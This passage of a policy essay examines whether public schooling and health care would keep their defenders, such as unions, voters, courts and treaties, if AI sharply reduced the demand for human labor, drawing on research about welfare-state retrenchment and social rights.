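By late 2026, basic income was one of several proposals for sharing the income from AI. Another was an AI dividend, paid from a public fund that owned shares in AI companies, much as the Alaska Permanent Fund invests oil revenue and pays every resident an annual dividend. A third, "universal basic capital", would give the shares directly to people.

Basic income has gained support in Germany. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz, traditionally cautious about the idea, now thinks it deserves serious consideration. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, has suggested that an unconditional basic income could soften the disruption. The head of Germany's employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and to create a similar number. German politicians are therefore discussing basic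 income even though officials there do not yet expect mass unemployment.

Sperling argues that equal payments undervalue work and would use up money that could create jobs, and that full employment gives workers the bargaining power to share in AI's gains. Conservatives have other objections. AEI's *The jobless AI future is still a long way off* predicts that human workers will remain necessary for the foreseeable future, and Matt Weidinger, writing for the same think tank, suspects that promises of "work-free benefits" are partly another attempt to expand the welfare state. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends unemployment insurance, which every American state already has. That would help someone who loses a job, but a school leaver who has never had one usually can't claim it.

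These payments give people money rather than education or health care. Mureithi, writing for a network that promotes basic income, says that basic income should not replace good public services. A finance minister might disagree, because a government that gives everyone a regular income can more easily argue that people should pay their own school fees and medical bills.

An equal payment would be a poor substitute for health care. The American figures for 2020 imply average health spending of about $10,300 per person. If the government ended all other funding and gave everyone that amount in cash, the payment would cover less than half of the average older person's costs but exceed twice the average child's. It would cover only a small part of the bill for a serious cancer. People could pool the risk by buying insurance, but sick people would pay more unless the state regulated the price.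 Schooling raises a similar problem because an equal payment gives as much to a childless adult as to a pupil whose school year costs $12,000.

Cash and services can also compete for the same money. Alaska's governor cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, and politicians have argued almost every year since over how to split the fund's income between dividends and services such as schools. Every resident notices a smaller check, while delayed repairs or the loss of a music teacher at one school affect fewer people. A large AI dividend could therefore become politically harder to cut than the services it was supposed to supplement.

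### Whether citizens could still make the state redistribute

Bruenig's remedy requires a government willing to tax and spend for people who do not work. Kulveit objects that relying on such a government assumes away the problem. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, he describes a pattern in his conversations about AI. When he says automation will reduce people's economic power, the people he talks to answer that the state will redistribute income. When he says states may become less responsive once they rely less on people's labor and taxes, they answer that democracy and cultural values will prevent this. When he says culture may also drift away from human interests, they look for an economic or political solution.

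Kulveit finds each answer reasonable by itself, but people become less necessary to the economy, the state and culture at the same time, so each protection may fail just when the others need its support. Suppose economic leverage, elections and public sympathy each have a one-in-five chance of failing to protect ordinary people. The chance that all three fail is 0.8% if the failures are independent, but could be as high as 20% if a collapse in labor demand would cause all three. Kulveit does not show that the failures would be so closely linked, but he is right that treating them as independent requires an argument.

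People who do not work can still vote. Retirees have had great influence over governments for decades without supplying labor, and if most adults did not work, a party that ignored them could hardly win an election. This argument is strong as long as elections are fair and governments obey the results.

The right to vote has sometimes depended on work, though. Until 1918, British people who received poor relief could lose their vote, and some American states had similar rules well into the twentieth century. Supporters argued that people who lived on public money should not decide how to spend it. Wealthy taxpayers in an AI-rich state might revive this argument if their taxes supported most of the electorate. Few people would knowingly vote to disenfranchise themselves, so these taxpayers would need to win voters over or bypass them.

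Retirees' success is also weaker evidence than it seems about a society without work. They vote in countries that still depend on workers, soldiers and officials. A government that canceled elections to cut pensions would risk strikes and disobedience from people with jobs, which protects retirees even though they cannot strike themselves. If hardly anyone had a job, people without jobs would have no such allies. But having jobs does not guarantee influence. In 2020 Belarusian workers went on strike against a disputed election, and President Lukashenko stayed in power.

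If Kulveit is right, the timing of a government's commitment to support people without work matters. Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, a German group that campaigns for basic income, wants basic income payments to begin before a labor market crisis, so that people have some security when it comes. Starting early would also help politically, because citizens would be asking for the program while the state still needed them. A later government could repeal the program, but it would then be taking money away from every voter.

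## Teachers, doctors and their unions as defenders of public budgets

People who work in schools and hospitals are more dependable defenders of those services than future claimants, who rarely organize to defend a benefit. Health and social care account for about one in ten jobs in the average OECD country, and education for about 7%. Many of these workers belong to unions or professional associations that can organize a campaign at short notice.

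Doctors defended public health care only after it began to pay them. In 1948 British doctors voted by about nine to one against the law that created the National Health Service (NHS). In 1962 doctors in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan went on strike for three weeks to stop the country's first universal medical insurance program. By 1989, when Margaret Thatcher's government proposed making British hospitals compete for patients, the British Medical Association was campaigning to protect the NHS.

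### Why governments find it hard to cut

The political scientist Paul Pierson explained why public programs are hard to cut once they exist in *Dismantling the Welfare State?*, a 1994 book on Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, and extended the argument to Germany and Sweden in *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996). Politicians can claim credit for expanding a program, but when they cut one they mostly try to avoid blame, because the losers are few, organized and angry, while the gains are spread so thinly that hardly anyone is grateful.

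Suppose a government could save $1 billion a year by cutting teachers' pay. Each of 100,000 teachers would lose $10,000, and each of 50 million taxpayers would save $20. If every teacher gave 2% of the threatened loss to a campaign against the cut, their union would have $20 million to spend. Taxpayers could match that with 40 cents each, but collecting the contributions would cost more than they brought in.

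Thatcher wanted a smaller state, and she had large majorities and few institutional checks. Yet British public spending on health rose from 4.8% to 5.1% of GDP between 1979 and 1990, after adjustment for the business cycle, while spending on education fell from 5.5% to 5.0%. After public protests, her government repeatedly dropped plans to restructure the NHS. Reagan cut unemployment insurance and aid to poor families in his first year, but Congress rejected further cuts in 1982. Education spending was the same share of American GDP at the end of the decade as at the start.

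These figures may understate what Reagan and Thatcher achieved, since a budget can hold steady while costs and needs grow. They also do not show that staff protected the budgets. The share of British workers in unions fell from over 55% in 1979 to 35% in 1993, and Thatcher defeated several unions outright, but she still left the NHS largely alone. Pierson concludes that mature programs can survive the decline of organized labor because their users defend them too. To find out how much staff contribute to that defense, we need cases in which their power changed but the users stayed the same.

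### Whether teachers' unions raise school spending

American states gave teachers bargaining rights at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without those rights. Terry Moe, a political scientist, argues in *Special Interest* (2011) that teachers' unions dominate American school politics. Few people vote in school board elections, so teachers can help choose the officials their union will negotiate with.

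*How Teachers' Unions Affect Education Production* (Hoxby, 1996) compared school districts that unionized at different times and found that unions increased school resources but made results worse. According to a Hoover Institution summary, spending per pupil rose by about 12% and teachers' salaries by 5%, and more pupils dropped out. In 2009 Michael Lovenheim corrected errors in the unionization data for three midwestern states, applied similar methods and found none of these effects.

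Agustina Paglayan, whose work on schooling and social order appeared earlier, then collected data on all 50 states back to 1919. As she reports in the Center for Global Development's *Politics Matters in Education Reform* (2019), laws requiring districts to bargain with teachers did not, on average, change spending per pupil, salaries or class sizes. She argues that this is because business groups and worried politicians organized in response, and most states that granted bargaining rights also banned teachers' strikes. Salaries rose modestly where teachers could both bargain and strike. The Economic Policy Institute's *Evidence shows collective bargaining—especially with the ability to strike—raises teacher pay* emphasizes that exception more, and adds that unionized teachers' pay is closer to that of comparable workers in other jobs.

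However, a bargaining law is a poor measure of a union's power, and unions may matter most when there is new money to divide. In *School Finance Reforms, Teachers' Unions, and the Allocation of School Resources*, Brunner, Hyman and Ju (2019) studied reforms that sent large amounts of state aid to local school districts. They ranked states by an index of union strength that includes membership, political activity and reputation as well as the law. In the states with the strongest unions, school spending rose by almost a dollar for each dollar of aid. In the states with the weakest, it rose by only about 20 cents, because districts cut their own school taxes by about 80 cents.

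States with strong unions are also richer and more urban, which could explain some of the difference. But Brunner and colleagues got similar results when they compared only districts on either side of a state border. Their finding is compatible with Paglayan's, since a union that cannot raise the budget in an ordinary year may still stop a council from turning a grant into a tax cut. A state made rich by AI would probably collect most of its revenue centrally and pass some on to local schools. If the schools had no strong defenders, much of that money could go to local tax cuts.

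### Wisconsin after Act 10

Wisconsin abruptly weakened its public-sector unions in 2011, when Governor Scott Walker, a Republican, signed Act 10. The law allowed most public employees to bargain only over base pay, and only for raises up to the rate of inflation. Unions lost the right to collect dues from paychecks and had to win a new vote every year to keep representing their members. Employees had to pay more toward their pensions and health insurance. Walker exempted police officers and firefighters, which divided the opposition, but as many as 100,000 people still protested at the state Capitol.

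The share of Wisconsin's public employees in unions fell from 50% in 2011 to about 22% in 2016, according to Baron (2018), in *The Effect of Teachers' Unions on Student Achievement*. Biasi and Sandholtz (2025), in *The Political Consequences of Controversial Education Reform*, estimate that teachers' unions lost 55% of their revenue per member within two or three years. Both studies rely on the law taking effect in each district only when its existing labor contract ran out. Baron finds that salaries fell by about 4% and that districts did not spend more on anything else. Biasi and Sandholtz estimate an immediate loss of about $1,000 a year in salary and $2,000 in benefits.

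The two studies found opposite effects on pupils' test scores. Baron finds that high school scores fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the first few years, mainly among weaker pupils, as more teachers moved between districts. Biasi and Sandholtz find that mathematics scores had risen by 0.15 standard deviations four years after a contract ended, perhaps because districts could now pay more to attract good teachers. The studies covered different pupils and tests, but both could be right if the law disrupted schools at first and improved them later.

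Neither study can show whether weaker unions led the state to spend less, because a smaller state budget would affect every district at once, whatever the date of its contract. Wisconsin ranked 11th among American states in spending per pupil in 2002 and 26th in 2023, according to the Wisconsin Policy Forum (2025), a research group. Spending rose by 2.4% after inflation over those years, compared with 21.1% nationally. Act 10 probably contributed to this slowdown by reducing the cost of benefits, but the state also cut the amount that districts could raise from aid and property taxes by 5.5% in 2011. Anne Chapman, who researched the slowdown, told WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, that Act 10 could explain only some of it.

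Walker survived a recall election in 2012 and won again in 2014. Biasi and Sandholtz estimate that Act 10 raised his vote by 1.4 percentage points in districts where it had taken effect, with larger gains where more families had school-age children. Pierson's argument implies that imposing such visible losses on an organized group should have lost him more support. But Act 10 took money from staff without depriving pupils of lessons or places. A government may be able to overcome opposition from a service's staff as long as the public sees no harm to the service it uses.

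Wisconsin's unions are still trying to overturn the law. A state appeals court upheld it in July 2026 (Bauer, 2026, *Wisconsin's appeals court overturns ruling that had restored collective bargaining power*), and in August the unions asked the state's supreme court to review the case.

### Defending jobs and defending quality

Staff want bigger budgets, but they also want a say in how the money is spent, and their choices may not help pupils most. Cook, Lavertu and Miller (2020), in *Rent-Seeking through Collective Bargaining*, compared school districts that received new tax revenue during contract negotiations with districts that received it well before. Districts in negotiations raised pay and benefits, drew down their reserves and saw no improvement in pupils' results. The others hired more teachers, and results improved. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think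 tank, the researchers add that the districts under union pressure later raised taxes further, apparently because they had promised more than they could afford.

Brunner and colleagues also find that strong unions directed more of the new money into salaries, yet pupils still gained. Ten years after a reform, test scores in low-income districts had risen by 0.16 standard deviations in states with strong unions and by 0.08 in states with weak ones. Strong unions may have made each dollar less effective, but they kept many more dollars in the schools. Any such inefficiency would be a reason to oppose them if school budgets were fixed, but protecting the budget matters more if the money could disappear altogether.

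### What happens if software teaches and diagnoses

Among the forces that sustain public health care and education, the influence of staff depends most directly on demand for labor, though the demand that matters is the state's rather than private firms'. Schools and hospitals might keep hiring people after offices had stopped. If they now employ 18 of every 100 workers and half of all other jobs disappeared, they would employ 18 of the remaining 59, or about 31%. Teachers and nurses would then have more influence than they have today, but they would also have more to lose if their jobs were cut, because there would be fewer other jobs to move to.

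If AI could also do the work of teachers and doctors, the budget would have different defenders. The table compares two ways a school system could spend $1 billion on teaching. In the first, it employs 100,000 teachers, who would lose $10,000 each, as before. In the second, it employs 10,000 teachers and buys software from a single company, and ten AI companies pay all of the taxes.

| If the state cuts $1 billion | With 100,000 teachers | With 10,000 teachers and AI |
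|---|---|---|
| Each teacher loses | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The software supplier loses | – | $900 million in sales |
| Each taxpayer saves | $20 (50 million people) | $100 million (ten companies) |

Each remaining teacher would have as much reason to fight as before, but there would be only a tenth as many to donate, march or vote. Their strikes would also do less damage. A strike now closes a school, and parents who have to be at work soon want it settled. If software kept teaching and the parents had no jobs to go to, the government could wait much longer to settle.

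The change in who pays the tax may matter even more. Pierson assumes that the savings from a cut are spread too thinly for anyone to campaign for them. That is true when millions of people earn wages and pay tax on them. But a company that would save $100 million a year could easily afford lobbyists, and ten such companies would find it easy to coordinate. Taxing consumption would avoid some of this problem by keeping the tax base broad, as long as people without wages had money to spend.

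### Rules that keep people in the room

Professions can protect their numbers through law. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative tasks. The state's association of social workers supported the ban. Nevada passed a similar law that year, which also bars public schools from using AI to replace counselors and psychologists in supporting pupils' mental health. Since January 2026, Oregon has reserved the title "nurse" for humans. A 2024 California law requires every community college course to have a qualified person as its instructor.

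Unions have also negotiated limits on AI. Nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at several large New York hospitals in January 2026, mainly over staffing, benefits and violence at work, but also over the use of AI. The contracts that Montefiore and Mount Sinai nurses approved in February included safeguards on AI.

These rules are meant to protect patients as well as jobs. Chatbots had given some distressed users dangerous advice before Illinois acted, and a nurse who objects to an algorithm may know something about the patient that is missing from its data. Legislators can also relax such rules when they see an advantage. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor having to approve each one.

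Staffing rules make services more expensive as well as harder to cut. Suppose a teacher costs $100,000 a year and AI tutoring costs $300 a pupil. Under a rule requiring one teacher for every 25 pupils, the total is $4,300 a pupil. With one adult for every 100 pupils, it would be $1,300. In a system with a million pupils, the rule keeps 30,000 more people employed, all with a reason to defend the budget, but it costs another $3 billion a year. In the inequality set out earlier, it raises both the political damage from cutting the service and the price of providing it. Voters who are fond of their schools may pay, but a government looking for savings would have much more to cut and could argue that it was cutting waste rather than education.

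### AI companies as a new lobby

The supplier in the table stands to lose $900 million in sales, so it would fight a cut harder than any individual teacher would, and it would not have to persuade thousands of people to contribute to a campaign. But it would be defending its contract, so it might accept a worse service or fewer pupils if the government paid it the same amount. It would also oppose a cheaper rival, even one that taught better.

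American health care already has a lobby of this kind. More than half of the people eligible for Medicare's private option are enrolled in it, and the government pays insurance companies for each of them. In 2025 the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments estimated that the government was spending about 20% more on these patients than it would have in the traditional public program. Insurers have campaigned effectively to protect those payments and have enlisted their customers to help. Their lobbying has kept money flowing into older people's care. Also in 2025, Congress approved large cuts to Medicaid, whose patients are poorer.

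Teachers and AI companies can be allies while budgets are growing. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest US teachers' union, announced a training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. The union gains some influence over how schools use AI, and the companies gain access to the people who will use their products. Both would welcome more money for schools, but they would be on opposite sides if a district had to choose between renewing its software and keeping its teachers.

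A company that both sold AI to schools and paid much of the tax that funded them would have mixed interests. If the supplier in the example were also one of the ten taxpayers, it would lose $900 million in sales from the cut and save $100 million in tax. It would probably defend the schools, while the other nine companies would want them cut. Citizens would then depend on the outcome of a dispute among companies, and would have little part in it themselves.

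### How long path dependence lasts

Past decisions can protect a service even when its defenders are weak. Pierson's best example is the public pension. Today's workers pay for today's retirees, so a government that switched to private saving would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' pensions and its own. Schools lack this protection. A pupil who leaves at 18 has no further claim on them, and a government that stopped admitting six-year-olds would owe nothing to children it had never taught. It would have to spend heavily on buildings and trained staff only if it later wanted to restart schooling.

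When the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states inherited free health care and very large medical workforces, but some of these health systems quickly collapsed. In Georgia, which also went through a civil war, government health spending fell from about $13 a person in 1990 to less than $1 in 1994. In Russia, it fell by roughly a third in real terms over the 1990s, and medical jobs survived better than the service did. Russia had at least as many doctors per person in 2000 as in 1990, but the state often paid them late and hospitals ran short of medicines, so patients paid out of their own pockets.

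After 2010 the European Union and the International Monetary Fund lent Greece money on condition that it kept public health spending at or below 6% of GDP, while GDP shrank by about a quarter. Public health spending fell by more than a third in five years, despite repeated general strikes. Most Greeks got their health insurance through work, so as unemployment rose, more than two million people lost their coverage. A new government restored their access to public hospitals in 2016, while unemployment was still above 20%. Elections evidently still influenced health policy, but people without jobs had waited years for treatment that the law had once guaranteed.

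In both cases the state had run out of money. An AI-rich state would have revenue but fewer reasons to spend it, and Pierson's cases suggest that change would then be slower. Sweden's experience in the early 1990s falls between the two. Its deficit passed 14% of GDP under a center-right government, which trimmed benefits and raised the retirement age but kept the system's structure.

A rich state that wants to withdraw from providing health care and education is more likely to follow the model of Thatcher's greatest success, which was in housing. Her government sold about 1.5 million public homes to their tenants and cut subsidies for the rest. Tenants who might have fought the policy benefited from it instead. A government could similarly close a local school and offer each family an AI tutor and part of the savings. Teachers would object, but many parents might accept, and the state could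 later let inflation erode the payment.

A state could also stop hiring. If 8% of teachers leave each year and nobody replaces them, half are gone in a little over eight years and more than four-fifths in twenty. No teacher loses a job, and the young people the schools would have hired never join the union.

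## Legal rights and pressure from abroad

Most states have promised schooling and health care to everyone, including people who do not work. A government that let its schools run down by not replacing teachers could therefore violate its constitution or an international treaty, even if it broke no employment contract.

### What the covenant requires

The most important treaty is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), which came into force in 1976. It had 172 parties by September 2024, according to the *Report on the seventy-fifth and seventy-sixth sessions* (2025) of the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. China ratified the covenant in 2001 and spoke at the committee's meeting with states in February 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026). The United States signed it in October 1977 (*United States of America Ratification History*)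 but has never ratified it, and so has no duty to carry it out.

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognizes everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of health. Article 13 requires free and compulsory primary schooling and commits states to making secondary and higher education free over time. It lists purposes of education such as personal development and taking part in a free society. Employment is not among them, so a country without jobs would still owe its children the same schooling.

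Few states could provide all of this at once, so Article 2 requires each to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" toward realizing the rights in full. Lawyers call this "progressive realization". It allows a poor country to take decades but demands more as the country gets richer. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The rights-based welfare state* notes that the clause also lets human rights bodies examine how governments raise and spend money. The committee that monitors the covenant regards taxation as essential to these rights, according to CESR's *UN CESCR issues historic statement on tax and human rights*. A country made rich by AI could hardly claim to lack resources if it had chosen not to tax its AI companies.

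The committee also presumes that deliberate backward steps violate the covenant. A government that withdraws a service has to show that it considered the alternatives and was already using all the resources it had. *Regional and inter-regional economic rules and the enforcement of the right to health* explains that, on health, the committee distinguishes states that are unable to pay from those that are unwilling, and treats unwillingness as a violation. Drago and Laine predict that governments will have the money but lose the desire to spend it on people, which the covenant does not excuse.

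However, the covenant protects services rather than budgets. The committee asks whether health care is available, accessible, acceptable and of good quality. If AI tutors taught children as well as human teachers for a tenth of the price, a state could comply with a much smaller school budget. Article 13 requires the conditions of teaching staff to keep improving, but it does not set a minimum number of teachers.

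### A committee without money or powers

States must report regularly to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, whose 18 members question officials and publish recommendations. The committee cannot fine anyone or overturn a budget. It considered 13 reports in 2024, and 33 more were waiting in late September that year, about two and a half years' work at that rate. In February 2026, 21 states had never submitted their first report, and 15 of those reports were more than ten years overdue, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Concludes Seventy-Ninth Session* (2026).

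At the time, the committee could not confirm the dates of its October session because the UN was short of money. ISHR, a group that supports human rights defenders, reports that the UN's treaty committees have lost 30% of their meeting time. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026) describes how 185 organizations called on states in September 2026 to renew their political and financial support. The shortage arises largely because members pay late or not at all, so a rich state can weaken the committees that monitor it by withholding its dues. The United States, which is supposed to supply 22% of the regular budget, contributes most to the shortage.

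Individuals can complain to the committee only if their country has accepted a separate protocol, which 29 countries had done by September 2024. China and the United States were not among them. In its February 2026 session, the committee dealt with 42 complaints, all about housing. It discontinued 39 and decided only two on their merits.

The committee has barely begun to consider AI. In November 2025 it adopted an official interpretation of the covenant's environmental aspects that did not mention AI. Surasky (2025) criticized this omission in *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. In February 2026 the committee held what its chair called an "initial reflection" on AI and the rights in the covenant.

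### Whether constitutional rights change budgets

Courts can enforce national constitutions. By 2012, 81% of constitutions included a right to education and 71% protected access to health care. *Rights without Resources* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2017) tested whether such rights lead governments to spend more and found no statistically significant or substantial increase.

In an earlier draft covering 186 countries, Chilton and Versteeg matched countries that had a constitutional right to education or health care with similar countries that lacked it, taking account of income, age structure, democracy and each country's general tendency to put rights in its constitution. Countries with the right had higher public spending, by 0.03% of GDP for education and 0.02% of GDP for health care, but both differences were smaller than their standard errors.

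These are effects within a single year, because the model holds the previous year's spending constant. If the education effect were real and recurred every year, it would eventually add up to almost 0.5% of GDP, or about a tenth of what rich countries spend on education. The study found no evidence of such a gradual increase, but it cannot rule one out.

In *Do Social Rights Affect Social Outcomes?*, Bjørnskov and Mchangama (2019) studied results rather than budgets. They compared the progress of 160 countries between 1960 and 2010 with each country's own long-run trend and found no robust benefit from rights to education, health or social security. In the 2013 working paper, an apparent gain in life expectancy disappeared when they left out El Salvador or Uruguay.

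They also found that education progressed more slowly in the years after a country adopted a right to it. But they measured education by the average schooling of people over 25. A six-year-old who started school because of the new right would not affect that average for almost two decades, so the right probably did not cause the slowdown.

Kavanagh (2015), in *The Right to Health*, found more hopeful results in data on 144 countries between 1970 and 2010. Mortality among children under five was about 8% lower where the constitution included a right to health, after adjusting for income, women's education, democracy and other factors. Like Chilton and Versteeg, Kavanagh found no significant rise in public health spending as a share of GDP. But governments in countries with the right paid for a larger part of all health care, and the share of one-year-olds vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus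 and whooping cough was 7.7 percentage points higher. A right to health might therefore lead a government to spend its money better without spending more.

Kavanagh relies more than Bjørnskov and Mchangama on comparisons between countries, so the right may partly reflect that a society already cared about health. Kavanagh's coefficients imply that child mortality was about 13% lower with the right in the most democratic countries, but less than 2% lower in the most autocratic.

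The studies also disagree about spending. Using data from 195 countries between 2000 and 2015, Rosevear (2017), in *Realizing Social Rights*, found moderately strong evidence that a right to health raises public health spending. All of these studies classify countries by the wording of their constitutions, which can mislead. Argentina's constitution has no explicit right to health, but its courts have enforced one through other rights and treaties, as *Analysing governments' progress on the right to health* notes.

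### Using rights to stop cuts

These studies test whether a new right leads a government to do more. An AI-rich state might already have good schools and hospitals, so it matters more whether an existing right would stop the state from cutting them. Judges may find it easier to block a cut than to order an expansion, since they can strike down a cut without designing a policy. According to Chilton and Versteeg's draft, the legal scholar David Landau found that courts rarely order reforms of a whole system, but that some have forbidden governments to cut social spending.

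In 2009 Latvia, which needed foreign loans to get through a financial crisis, cut pensions by 10%, and by 70% for pensioners with jobs. Its Constitutional Court annulled the cuts within months and ordered the government to repay the money. If a court could do this in a country that was nearly bankrupt, a court in a rich country would have stronger grounds to do the same. But a pension is a sum owed to a particular person, and people would find it harder to show in court that a school had become worse because a government had let its budget fall behind costs for ten years.

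Courts also depend on governments to obey them. In 2010 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a 98% tax on certain severance payments, and parliament responded by barring the court from reviewing most budget and tax laws.

### How South Africans won a drug that prevents HIV in babies

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to health care services, within the state's available resources. In an early test of that right in 1997, the Constitutional Court found that a hospital had applied its rationing guidelines fairly, so it refused to order dialysis for a man named Soobramoney, who died within a week.

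Five years later, the Treatment Action Campaign (TAC), a movement of people living with HIV, won a case about nevirapine, a drug that roughly halved the risk of a mother passing on the virus at birth when she and her baby each took one dose. The manufacturer had offered to supply it free for five years, but the government, whose president questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, provided it at only two public pilot sites in each province. The court ordered the government to lift this restriction and let public hospitals prescribe nevirapine where doctors thought it necessary.

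The order was cheap to carry out and easy to check, unlike a demand for dialysis for everyone who needed it. TAC had also organized large demonstrations and attracted foreign attention. Some provinces began to widen access before the judgment, and TAC went back to court when one province, Mpumalanga, still lagged months after it. WORLD Policy Analysis Center's *Constitutional approaches to the right to health* (2020) credits the ruling with saving hundreds of thousands of lives, although pressure outside court also contributed.

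The political scientists Steven Friedman and Shauna Mottiar reported in 2004 that about 80% of TAC's members were unemployed. People without jobs could therefore organize, sue and win. But they had the support of the main trade union federation, and the government obeyed court rulings.

Lawsuits often help people who are better off. Colombian courts have ordered treatment for large numbers of individual patients, but Landau found that much of the benefit went to those who could afford to sue. Chilton and Versteeg add that people who can win treatment for themselves in court may have less reason to campaign for everyone else.

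### American rulings on school funding

Versteeg and Zackin note in *The Presence and Persistence of Social Rights in U.S. Constitutional Law* that the US Constitution is widely described as lacking enforceable social rights. But state constitutions require public schools, and between 1971 and 2010 courts in 28 states overturned their state's school funding system, usually because poor districts had much less to spend.

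Kirabo Jackson, Rucker Johnson and Claudia Persico measured the results in 2016. They followed children born between 1955 and 1985 into adulthood, and compared those who had left school before a ruling with younger children from the same district who were still in school when the money arrived. Spending 10% more per pupil throughout twelve years of school led to 0.31 more years of education, wages about 7% higher, and a yearly chance of being poor as an adult that was 3.2 percentage points lower. Children from poor families gained most.

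These school funding rulings are the best evidence that a legal right can move large sums of money and that the money helps. But much of the measured benefit came through wages, and would shrink if there were few jobs. The rulings also worked better where schools had other defenders, such as strong teachers' unions. Brunner and colleagues found that districts in states with weak teachers' unions used most of their new state aid to cut local taxes.

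A court can also require equal funding without making it generous. California's supreme court demanded more equal school funding in the 1970s. In 1978 the state's voters capped property taxes, and spending per pupil then fell behind the national average. The economist William Fischel argues that the rulings contributed to the tax revolt, because homeowners no longer saw their taxes improve their own schools.

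Some courts have defined an adequate education, and their definitions are only partly about work. In 1989 Kentucky's supreme court listed seven abilities that schools must develop. One was to compete in academics or the job market, and another was to choose and pursue a life's work. The other five included understanding government, looking after one's health and appreciating the arts. A state that no longer needed workers could ask a court to drop the two about work, but it would still have to teach the rest.

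### Why foreign pressure works better on poor states

Other governments can make it expensive to neglect schools and hospitals. The European Union, for example, lowers tariffs for some poorer countries that ratify and carry out 27 international agreements, including the covenant. Sri Lanka lost these preferences in 2010 over human rights abuses and regained them in 2017. Lenders and aid donors can also set conditions, though these do not always favor services. Greece's creditors required it to limit public health spending.

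A threat to cut aid and trade works only if the target would lose more money than it would save by cutting the service. Suppose a poor country could save $500 million a year by closing schools but would lose $800 million in aid and trade, so it would keep them open. An AI-rich state that could save $300 billion would ignore the same penalty.

Foreign customers could instead threaten to stop buying the country's AI services. But if those services were worth $200 billion a year more to them than the next best alternative, carrying out the threat would mean giving up that much each year to protect another country's schools. They would be more willing to make the threat if a rival country sold AI that was nearly as good.

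Evidence about treaties only weakly supports the idea that poorer states respond more. Reinbold (2019), in *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, compared 43 less developed countries that adopted the convention in 1990 with a weighted average of others that adopted it after 1992, and found a possible extra fall in child mortality. *Did the UN convention on the rights of the child reduce child mortality* found that short-term trends changed after ratification in most groups of countries but not in rich autocracies, though the longer-term trend changed there too. Almost every country has ratified the convention, so few non-ratifying countries are left for comparison.

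Reputation can influence powerful states when they are competing for allies. In 1952 the US government urged the Supreme Court to end racial segregation in schools, partly because segregation damaged the country's standing abroad during the Cold War. Two rival states made rich by AI might likewise want to show that their citizens lived well. Without such a rivalry, a powerful state can ignore criticism with little risk to itself. In November 2025 the United States did not attend its scheduled review by the UN Human Rights Council.

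### Schooling as a mark of a modern state

Governments also copy one another without being threatened. The sociologists John Meyer, John Boli, Francisco Ramirez and colleagues argue that mass schooling spread because it came to be expected of any nation-state, and that new governments set up education ministries for the same reason. In a study of more than 120 countries between 1870 and 1980, Meyer, Ramirez and Yasemin Soysal found that enrollment grew in similar ways in very different countries and accelerated after the Second World War. Industrialization and urbanization explained little of the pattern.

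If they are right, states could keep their schools even after they stopped needing workers, because a state without schools would look backward. The same process may explain why so many constitutions promise services that governments do not deliver, since copying a clause costs much less than running a hospital. In 2010, 65% of strongly autocratic countries had a constitutional right to health, compared with 29% of high-income countries.

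Poor and newly independent states had a particular reason to set up schools, because they wanted recognition, loans and expert advice from countries that already had them. Other states would copy the leading AI states. If those states replaced schools with a tutoring app and a small allowance, governments elsewhere might come to see that as the modern way to educate children, and decline could spread in the same way that schooling did.

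### What rights are worth without a movement

The political scientist Beth Simmons argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties work mainly within countries. Ratification puts an issue on the national agenda, gives lawyers something to cite, and encourages people to demand what their government has promised. She finds the largest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor harsh dictatorships, where people have a reason to organize and some chance of success. On this view, the committee's weakness matters less because groups like TAC enforce the treaties.

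But that makes legal rights depend on the political voice they are supposed to supplement. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) argue that the right to form unions or political parties changes what governments do because it creates organizations that can defend it. Individual rights, such as free speech, do not change what governments do, and Chilton and Versteeg think rights to schooling and health care have the same weakness.

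A right to form unions would do little for people without jobs. They could still use a right to form political parties, because parties don't depend on anyone wanting their members' labor. In an AI-rich state, fair elections and freedom to organize might therefore protect schools better than a constitutional clause promising education.

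## Moral and civic reasons to provide schooling and care

Fair elections would protect schools only if voters had a reason to want them, and preparing children for paid work has never been the only reason. Plato and Aristotle both proposed compulsory public schooling for the children of all citizens, for purposes other than supplying employers with workers.

The moral case for health care is simple because curing patients makes them better off whether or not anyone would hire them. Schooling is harder to defend because it takes up years of childhood, most pupils have no choice about attending, and adults often tell them they will need it to get a job.

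### Reasons that do not depend on pay

The American philosopher John Dewey thought of democracy as a way for a community to learn. Levine writes in *democracy as education, education for democracy* that Dewey counted as education anything that made people better able to take part in democracy. Dewey wanted schools to have children solve problems together, because he thought people develop fully only by living that way.

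The political theorist Amy Gutmann turned this ideal into a claim on public money in her 1987 book *Democratic Education*. Gutmann's *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship* (2021) restates the claim that every child has a right to an education good enough for equal citizenship. According to *Supplement for Sixth Class*, a set of teaching notes on the book, some children may get a better education than others only if every child gets enough to take part effectively in politics. Above that threshold, voters decide how much schooling matters compared with other goods. A majority that lost interest in schools could therefore cut school spending a long way before violating Gutmann's principle.

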